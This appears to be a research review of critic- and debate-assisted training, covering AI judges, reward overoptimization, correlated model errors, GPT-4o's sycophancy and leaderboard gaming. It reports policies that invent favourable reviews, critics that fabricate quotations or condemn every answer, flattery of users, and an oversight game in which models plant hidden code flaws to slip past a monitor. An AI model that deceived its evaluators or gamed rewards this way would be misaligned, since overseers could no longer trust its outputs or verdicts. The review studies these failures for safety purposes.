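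After reaching 128, the solution added an invented review in which a critic finds no flaws and the judge calls the argument simple and correct, although this arm had no critic. It then repeated that the answer was easy to follow. The judge restated the argument step by step, including the faulty assumption, and accepted it. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

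A critic caught a subtler mistake in the AB arm. The task was to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The policy's answer came to about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The policy had found a lower bound for one of the sums in the problem and assumed the sum could reach it. The critic objected, in under 100 words, that no positive numbers produce that value. The judge checked the objection at length, confirmed it and rejected the solution.

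Tricks for convincing the judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained policies on only a fifth of the problems, the one that learned from known answers earned much more reward on the training problems than on the validation problems. The gap was much smaller for the policy that learned from the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while each problem requires its own mathematics. If so, a policy could learn a trick from a few problems and use it everywhere.

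Two simpler remedies without a critic failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, which is how developers usually collect human feedback, made the policy exploit the judge faster. Requiring short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a quicker decline.

### A weaker judge

To test a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself, Kenton and colleagues switched off its private reasoning and told it to answer in fewer than 50 words. This judge's MCC clearly held up best in ABA, followed by AB and then A, and the policy's accuracy followed the same order. Early tests with the normal judge had shown no advantage in adding a rebuttal, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* also found none in debates without training.

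With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) started lower than the normal judge's in AB but declined at a similar rate, and the policy reached nearly the same accuracy. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start.

To see why this could be true, suppose that half of a policy's solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 60% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is only 0.15, but correct solutions still get 0.15 more reward on average than wrong ones, which is enough to move the policy towards correct solutions over many thousands of attempts. The policy learns much faster with a judge that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, which has an MCC of 0.85. But if the policy learns to get 95% of its wrong solutions accepted too, correct solutions no longer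 get more reward than wrong ones.

The starting level must matter to some extent, because an advantage that is too small would be indistinguishable from noise. The inference also comes from comparing a few curves, not from an experiment that varied the two properties separately.

The comparison of rates also implies that the normal judge was slowly deteriorating in AB. Assistance therefore delayed the judge's decline but did not stop it, even though accuracy held until the end of the run. Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimization against any fixed source of reward to eventually find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents this. Their runs don't establish whether a critic that keeps training could prevent it indefinitely.

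### When the critic sways the judge

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early tests without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem. The policy's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects everything, correct solutions earn no more than wrong ones, and the policy has nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the critic.

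Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, but a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle error. The limit would especially handicap a critic facing an obfuscated argument, where no single step is easy to fault.

Even with a limit, the weakened judge was easily swayed in AB. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that it had misread the problem, using capitals and bold type. The normal judge was harder to sway. In one case, the critic claimed that a correct solution about a geometric sequence contradicted itself over a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

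Instructions did little to keep the critic honest. The default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. The reward also overrode instructions to mislead. Policies told to write convincing wrong solutions soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because that was an easier way to win. In one run with the weakened judge, the researchers told both roles to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them, yet the policy's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate.

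In their blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic can be acceptable. They compare it to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Users see only the policy's first solution, so the critic should be judged by whether its pressure improves that solution. They concede that the critic's shouting doesn't inspire confidence.

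Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) observed both sides of this in a smaller experiment, reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder questions of a standard mathematics test, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. One debate format had a single critique, and the other added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic. In both formats, accuracy on new questions ended up between the levels reached by consultancy and by training on known answers.

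In the longer format, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution was right, then attacked it in its final speech, when the policy could no longer reply. These tactics also misled a stronger judge, but more slowly.

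Accuracy kept rising anyway, probably because the training algorithm that Wells and colleagues used compares each solution's reward with the average for other solutions to the same question. A general increase in rejections therefore largely cancels out, as long as the judge still rejects correct solutions a little less often than wrong ones.

The false-acceptance rate alone would hide this failure, because a judge who rejects most solutions also accepts few errors. These results are less certain than Google DeepMind's because they come from a single run of each format, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

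### Whether the critic needs training too

If a policy learns to exploit a fixed critic, training the critic alongside it should help. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that training both roles together was essential. But Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in which a fixed critic may do better than a trained one.

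Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) studied this question by selecting among sampled outputs instead of training a model. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that the solution was right. From these estimates, the team could calculate what would happen if the policy submitted the best of n solutions and the critic chose the most damaging of m critiques.

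The calculation uses only existing texts. If the 50 solutions are ranked from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank 50), best-of-n selects the solution of rank r with probability (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ. The top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2% at n = 1 to about 18% at n = 10. The same formula applies to the critic's choice, with the ranking reversed.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone increased approval but reduced accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy and lowered approval. A critic also reduced this problem on mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

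The team then optimized the critic as well, by having it choose the most damaging of ten critiques. This made no measurable difference to the policy's accuracy. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the policy more room to think worked better than debate. The main results come from only 28 questions, mostly ones that Sonnet got wrong fairly often, though a further test on 30 randomly chosen questions gave similar results.

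These results don't necessarily contradict Google DeepMind's. Arcadia Alignment only selected the best of up to 20 solutions, which is a KL divergence of at most about 2 by the formula that Gao and colleagues use. Selection also picks only from what the policy already writes, so it can't teach the policy a new trick, such as impersonating the judge, to use on every question. A fixed critic may be good enough under such light optimization and still fail after a long training run. The team says that optimizing the critic might become useful only once the policy has begun to exploit the fixed one.

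Researchers have barely begun to train models with the protocols that have stronger theoretical guarantees. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but still describe the outcome as a misalignment of incentives.

### Selecting for persuasive arguments

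An earlier experiment tested optimization for persuasiveness with both human and AI judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models argue about reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. They generated several versions of each speech and kept the one that a judge model found most convincing. They chose speeches the same way for consultants, which argued unopposed.

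The judges could read the arguments and the verified quotations but not the stories. This restriction imitated a gap in knowledge between experts and evaluators. Without debate, AI judges answered 48% of the questions correctly and people answered 60%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. Consultancy helped both groups less. Selecting more persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, which suggests that when both sides are persuasive, the skill helps the side with the right answer more.

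Two features make this weaker evidence about RLHF. The first comparison is between judges with almost no information and judges who receive verified quotations, so much of the gain may come from learning what the story says. An evaluator who has the text would gain less. The researchers also assigned each debater an answer to defend. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about experiments of this kind, describes consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF, with an even chance that the consultant must defend the wrong answer. Optimization could therefore change how well a model argued, but not how often its answer was right. In the four-category example, most of the benefit of training with a critic came from a larger share of correct answers, and this design keeps that share fixed.

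Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also trained the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Judges became more accurate, whereas earlier attempts to train debaters had not produced a significant gain. But the debaters still had to defend assigned answers, wrong ones as often as right ones, so this experiment doesn't test whether a policy's own answers improve either.

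### Training runs that use the right answers

Some experiments include a critic in training but use gold labels to decide which critiques to reward or keep. They show what critics can learn when the correct answers are known, as in Kirchner and colleagues' work with verifiers, but not whether critiques protect an evaluator who doesn't know the answers.

Kenton and colleagues ran one such experiment to find out why their critic's reward stopped rising early. They fixed the policy and trained only the critic, in two ways. They rewarded one critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded the other when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently recognise more errors than it could persuade the judge to act on. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from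 or too reluctant to change its mind. In assisted evaluation, a better critic won't lower the false-acceptance rate if the evaluator ignores what it finds.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to help the policy instead of the evaluator. A weak model comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.7% of 60 AIME problems on its first attempt. After comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter critic that could solve only 40% by itself, it solved 75%, a gain of two problems. The gain was larger on an instruction-following test with a different pair of models, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

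They then train the stronger model to write, without a critique, the kind of answer it would write with one. A critique enters the training data only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. Jin and colleagues present the method as a realistic option when reliable labels are unavailable, but checking that the revised answer is correct requires such labels. Without that check, misleading critiques would also enter the training data. In a test that deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, critiques helped less, and in one case they didn't help at all.

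### How far AI judges can stand in for people

Some of the tricks that worked on AI judges in these experiments would hardly fool a person. For example, a person would probably wonder why the solution to the letter problem included its own favourable review. The decline without a critic may therefore be faster with an AI judge than with people. The critic's vehemence might also sway people less, especially once they noticed that it objects to everything.

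But that experience could make things worse. The AI judges never updated, so they gave the last critique as much attention as the first. People who repeatedly see the same exaggerated complaint may start to skip critiques, including valid ones. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that people use valid objections better than weak AI judges do, so the benefit could also be larger with human evaluators.

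Kenton and colleagues also point out that their judge and policy have similar designs and training data, so the two may share blind spots that a person wouldn't have, and a person would have different ones. They chose a subject in which claims can be checked by calculation. Where correctness is a matter of degree, as in research or advice, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only plausible.

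They expect AI judges to be normal in future training, with each generation of models judging the next, because people can't read task attempts that run to millions of tokens. If so, their experiment is a small version of that training, and people's role is to design the rules and audit the results. Developers who still rely on human verdicts would also need a reward model that learns from people's assisted verdicts and predicts them during training, which none of these experiments include. The policy could then exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as those that the evaluators and the critic share.

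## Whether the effect grows with capability

The training runs with an assisted judge each used a single policy model, so they can't show whether a critic would protect the evaluator better or worse if the policy were more capable. Studies that compare weaker and stronger models often use the word "capability" for different things:

- policy size, which here includes the data and computing power that went into the policy before any training on approval
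- optimization pressure, which is how far training on approval then moves that policy
- critic strength, which is how many of the policy's errors the critic can find and explain
- the gap between policy and evaluator, which is how much better the policy is at the task than whoever gives the verdict

With each new generation of models, developers usually start from a larger policy, train it for longer and build a better critic from it, while the human evaluators stay the same. Because these changes happen together, comparing one generation with the next can't show which of them made errors easier or harder to catch.

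Even policy size alone can have different effects. In the four-category example, 30% of the starting outputs are correct. Suppose a larger policy starts with 60% correct, and developers train it with the same critic and the same penalty (β = 0.2). The result depends on which errors the larger policy has stopped making:

| Starting policy | False-acceptance rate after training with the critic | Accepted errors as a share of all outputs |
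|---|---|---|
| 30% correct | 45% | 4.5% |
| 60% correct, same mix of errors | 45% | 1.4% |
| 60% correct, subtler errors | 61% | 4.2% |

In the last row, 10% of the starting outputs contain visible errors, 20% contain errors that only the critic reveals, and 10% contain errors that both the evaluator and the critic miss. This policy is initially correct twice as often as the original, but accepted errors hardly fall because it also starts with twice as many errors that both miss.

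### Summaries from weaker and stronger models

Saunders and colleagues had five models write summaries and critique them. Because the models had different pre-training data, the researchers ranked them by how well they predicted the human examples used in fine-tuning, not by size. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the best.

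Either the better models wrote more flawless summaries, or the flaws in their summaries were harder to see. Suppose 5% of the weakest model's summaries are flawless and people overlook the flaws in 10% of the rest, so they find no flaw in about 15% of all its summaries. That figure would rise to about 30% for a better model if 22% of its summaries were flawless and people still overlooked the flaws in 10% of the rest, or if 5% were flawless but people overlooked the flaws in 26% of the rest. The false-acceptance rate rises only in the second case, from 10% to 26%.

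Evaluators found flaws in more of the strongest model's summaries when they saw critiques, so they must have overlooked some on their own. But the researchers didn't repeat that test with weaker models, so we can't tell from it whether people overlook more flaws as models improve.

The researchers also paired critics and policies of different strengths. Stronger critics did better on summaries from the same policy, but stronger policies wrote summaries that were harder for the same critic to critique. When each model critiqued its own summaries, the improvement in critiquing outweighed the added difficulty, so stronger models wrote helpful critiques more often. This supports building the critic from the newest model instead of keeping an old one.

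One version of this measurement counts only summaries in which a person had already found a flaw. That leaves out the flaws people overlook, which matter most for the false-acceptance rate. The trend also held across all summaries, but people still decided which critiques were helpful, and they may have accepted some false ones.

On four artificial tasks with automatic gold labels, the results were similar but less consistent. Critiques helped only the larger models improve their own answers, so a critic may need a minimum level of skill to be useful. The paper says there is "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". It also leaves open "whether the trend would also go away if we use reinforcement learning" for both answering and critiquing. This is a serious doubt because the models learned by imitation, so they weren't rewarded for hiding flaws from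 evaluators.

### Missed bugs and the critic's computing power

McAleese and colleagues tested different critics on the same programs. They trained critics from the GPT-4 family, using between about a ten-thousandth and all of GPT-4's pre-training compute. Contractors checked whether each critique mentioned the bug that another contractor had inserted. Critics with more pre-training missed fewer bugs, and those trained to write critiques missed substantially fewer than ordinary ChatGPT models.

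The team extended the curve for ChatGPT and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT, the specially trained critic, did without the search step that lengthens its critiques. The researchers call the extrapolation naive, but it suggests that a developer can make a critic much stronger without using a larger model. A critic smaller than the policy might therefore still catch the policy's errors if they are of a kind it was trained to find.

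The estimate applies only to inserted bugs, which closely resemble the critic's training data. On naturally occurring bugs, the critic could be less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT, partly because that version had more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT whose training was closer to its own, the critic found more of these bugs and made fewer false claims.

The curve also doesn't show whether critics keep pace with policies. A larger policy would write different programs with different bugs, but every critic reviewed the same kind of program. The contractors deliberately chose bugs that ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT sometimes missed, which may have made the strongest critics look worse than they would on an ordinary sample of equally serious bugs. The curve measures only missed bugs, so it doesn't show whether false alarms rose or fell with size.

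### Larger policies trained on the same reward

Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit a flawed reward model sooner. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

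One explanation they offer is that training mostly changes how often a policy produces outputs it could already produce. Under this explanation, a larger policy starts with a better model of how people write but doesn't search harder for the reward model's mistakes. If that is right, size and optimization pressure are largely separate, at least for models like these. Similarly, in the research on political persuasion, training and prompts mattered more than model size.

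But two policies from the GPT-3 era are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the pattern may not hold once models can. And because a gold model supplied the labels, the result is not evidence about errors that fool people.

For direct preference optimization and similar methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Larger models may therefore be less prone to crude tricks, but in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

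The amount of optimization a reward model can withstand also depends on its data. Aouad and colleagues derive that the KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n selection, this means n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons k times during a run would add b × d × log k to the final gold score, if each stage follows the same curve. Here d is the total distance the policy moves, and b is the constant from their formula for reinforcement learning. More optimization is therefore less harmful if developers also collect more labels. Aouad and colleagues' result allows for random mistakes in the labels, but neither calculation covers mistakes that evaluators make consistently.

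### Debates between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap between policy and evaluator directly. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch the other player, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Models play both roles against one another, and each model gets one Elo score per role. If G is the Guard's score and H is Houdini's, then:

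P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives it 64%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%.

The researchers compare these scores with each model's general score from Chatbot Arena. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability no longer helps. They fit a simpler curve where the data don't show both flat parts. The slope of the rising part is the number of points of game skill a model gains for each extra point of general ability.

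In the debate game, a model (Houdini) argues both sides of a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) that can't see the source text picks the winner. On questions from TruthfulQA, stronger models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no better at getting wrong answers accepted. This is plausible, because a stronger debater also argues better for the right answer. Two of the other three sets of questions showed a similar pattern. On the third, the performance of both judges and debaters changed little with model strength.

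Engels and colleagues then use the fitted lines to estimate how often a chain of oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. With the best number of steps, they estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first judge. That is barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The models in the study span only 274 points, so the estimate goes beyond the gaps the researchers tested.

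If the debaters' line really is flat, success in a single debate depends on the judge's ability and hardly on the gap. A human evaluator would do no worse against stronger debaters, but wouldn't improve along with them as an AI judge might. The game also fixes how often each side argues for a wrong answer, and no model is trained on the verdicts.

A second game uses APPS, the collection of programming problems from Wen and colleagues' experiment. Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a program, which must still pass its original tests, produce a wrong output on one chosen input, and escape the Guard's notice. Houdini's skill rose faster than the Guard's, and the estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points was only 10%. However, stronger models won more often as Houdini because they produced more working flaws. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working flaw written by a stronger model.

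This is some evidence that more capable models don't automatically write subtler errors. But the flaws were often obvious to people, and the models were following instructions rather than learning from feedback which flaws go unnoticed. The experiments ended in April 2025, so they also provide little evidence about current models.

### When the policy and the critic make the same mistakes

Better critics help less if they fail on the same questions as the policy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap with a score called CAPA:

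CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, based on the probabilities each assigns to the options. The chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models each give the right option a 70% probability on average, and every question has four options. Their chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 52%. If they actually agree 64% of the time, their score is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

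Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity scores were higher among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

This doesn't necessarily mean that a newer critic misses a larger share of a newer policy's errors. A simpler measure, k, is based only on whether answers are right or wrong. If the critic and the policy have the same error rate e, the critic also answers incorrectly on a share e + k × (1 − e) of the questions that the policy gets wrong. If both error rates fall from 50% to 20% and k stays at 0.2, that share falls from 60% to 36%, and k would have to rise to 0.5 to keep it at 60%. A critic also sees the policy's answer, so it may notice a mistake that it would have made itself.

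The same paper gives more direct evidence on judges. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and they favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and approval remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The link was weaker for the larger Qwen and Llama judges than for the smallest ones, so a more capable judge may be less biased even if its errors overlap more with those of its peers. The study shows only correlations and didn't test critiques.

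Newer studies also find that judges share many errors:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single judge did better than a panel's majority vote, because the other judges often repeated one another's mistakes.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
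- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes frontier models and finds that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make errors more independent. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that errors stayed correlated when the researchers switched to each company's more expensive model. Some of these may not be real errors, since unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters could also explain them.

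A developer therefore can't count on a different company's model, or a more expensive one, to catch errors the first critic missed. But these studies don't establish that the overlap is still growing, and none of them trains a policy to exploit it.

### Which variables the studies change

| Study | What varies | What stays fixed | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Strength of policy and critic | Human evaluators, training by imitation | Critics improve faster than summaries become harder to critique |
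| McAleese and colleagues | Critic's pre-training compute | Type of program and inserted bug | Stronger critics miss fewer bugs |
| Gao and colleagues | Policy size and optimization pressure | Reward model within each comparison | Pressure eventually lowers the gold score; policy size makes little difference |
| Engels and colleagues, debate | Ability of judge and debaters | Questions, no training | Judges improve; debaters stay about the same |
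| Engels and colleagues, code | Ability of Guard and Houdini | Programming problems, no training | Stronger models plant more working flaws, but not subtler ones |
| Goel and colleagues | Model accuracy | Multiple-choice questions, no critiques | Errors overlap more, beyond chance |
| Kenton and colleagues | Judge strength, assistance and length of training | Starting policy | Assistance slows the judge's decline |

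No study here trains policies of different strengths both with and without critique assistance. Kenton and colleagues come closest, comparing assisted and unassisted training with a normal judge and a weakened one, always starting from the same policy. Weakening the judge changes the gap between policy and evaluator. A rebuttal helped the weakened judge but had shown no advantage with the normal one. In Elasky and colleagues' tests on fixed answers, the critic's benefit nearly disappeared when the judge was as large as the critic. Both results suggest that assistance matters more when the evaluator is weaker, but both studies varied the evaluator, not the policy.

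Neither trend shows what happens when a larger policy trains for longer against a critic built from the same model. The favourable trend for self-critiques comes from policies that had no incentive to hide flaws, and the judge's decline during training comes from a single policy.

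## Evidence from deployed systems

Most experiments on training on human approval use small models, short runs or AI models in place of human evaluators. Developers of deployed systems combine several rewards, run their usual checks and release the result to millions of people. These systems can therefore show whether the problems seen in experiments get past developers' real precautions.

The main weakness of evidence from deployed systems is that most outputs have no gold label. An error is recorded only if someone notices it, so a fall in reported errors could mean that the model is making fewer errors or that people are missing more of them. The known failures are also likely to be the conspicuous ones.

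### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt in response. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

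In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

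Before its release, the update did well in offline tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good test results and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

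The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. If training teaches a model to earn more thumbs-ups, a trial that counts them will look good whether or not the answers are better. The expert testers, who judged the model by a different standard, were the only people in this account who noticed a problem before the release.

OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it calls its explanation of the combined changes an early assessment. Neither report compares versions trained with and without the new reward, so neither establishes that training on approval caused the sycophancy. Such training is still a plausible cause, because the experiments with simulated user feedback had produced similar behaviour and OpenAI could inspect the training.

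OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, partly through feedback from users. This is only mildly reassuring, because flattery repeated across many conversations is easy to recognise, but a user who receives one plausible wrong figure may never find out. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and hallucination (made-up claims), even when user trials look good.

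### Approval from users and from paid evaluators

Unlike paid evaluators, users who give a thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions, and nobody asks them to check an answer first. They may approve of it because it comforts them or agrees with them. The policy can also learn to treat some users differently from others, as it did with the simulated users. OpenAI reports that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

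Paid evaluators usually judge answers to other people's requests, so flattery should influence them less than it influences users. Developers can also give them instructions and time, pay them more for correct verdicts, and show them a critic's comments. A user who clicks thumbs-up after an ordinary chat gets none of this. The GPT-4o episode is therefore evidence about training on user satisfaction, not about how often paid evaluators accept wrong answers or whether a critic would help them.

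### Leaderboards as a target

Wen and colleagues used votes from the site Chatbot Arena for their general reward model. The site also publishes a ranking of models, which its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), calculates from the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to optimize for votes.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version", and the standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model's answers were consistently longer,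 more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Meta denied training on test sets and attributed the uneven quality that users reported to early problems with how various services ran the models.

LMArena's style control adjusts rankings for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists by including them in the scoring formula, so that a model's score reflects what these features don't explain. With style control on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, so its success didn't come from formatting and length alone. Its tone may have helped too, since it was among the models that dropped in rank when LMArena also adjusted for emoji and emotional tone.

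Meta customized a model for human preference, and people preferred it to the standard version, but we don't know how Meta customized it. The votes have no gold labels, so we can't tell from them whether people accepted more of the model's errors. The standard version ranked 32nd, but The Decoder notes that the differences in score were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the low rank doesn't mean that the standard version was bad.

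Developers can also gain votes by choosing among finished models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and part of the gain is luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins this wide, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. The paper's simulation also shows a gain, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for its size. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

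Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from Chatbot Arena. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only how much of the training data came from the site. They then used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers to 500 prompts from the site with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
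|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data clearly caused the higher win rate, and the model's general knowledge didn't improve. But the researchers didn't reward the model for winning votes. It may have become better at the kinds of request that the site's visitors make, which would be a real but narrow improvement.

### How much style affects votes

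In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, answer length had the largest coefficient of the measured features, at 0.238. The coefficient for headers was 0.029, and the one for a very positive tone was about the same. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

Newer evidence comes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. They estimated the effect of each feature after accounting for which model wrote the answer, so the results don't just reflect better models using more bold text. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text, relative to the other answer, was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that corresponds to a chance of about 53% instead of 50%. For the same increase in vocabulary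 variety, the chance was about 54%.

These effects are small for a single vote, but they can change the rankings because models often have similar scores. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved one version of Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th.

Both analyses are observational, and style can be a sign of quality, since a longer answer may be more complete and one with a list may be easier to follow. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with other benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjustment made the rankings a better measure of capability. If the effects are causal, a developer can gain votes by changing how an answer is presented without making it more accurate. But presentation may help right answers as much as wrong ones, so these studies don't show that it makes voters worse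 at telling them apart.

### Twice as many code changes

Software companies keep detailed records of what people approve. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, colleagues usually review it, and someone merges it into the program. If the change turns out to be bad, the team can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at an unnamed software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

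The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The merge rate, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, fell from 91% to 85%. This raised the share of pull requests that nobody merged from 9% to 15%. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the researchers' model, reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

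A flat revert rate seems to suggest that quality held up. But a faulty change leads to a revert only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The made-up figures below show how the same revert rate can arise in two ways after output doubles:

| | Merged changes | Faulty | Noticed and reverted | Revert rate | Faulty changes left in place |
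|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2% | 20 |
| After AI, same quality | 2,000 | 80 | 40 | 2% | 40 |
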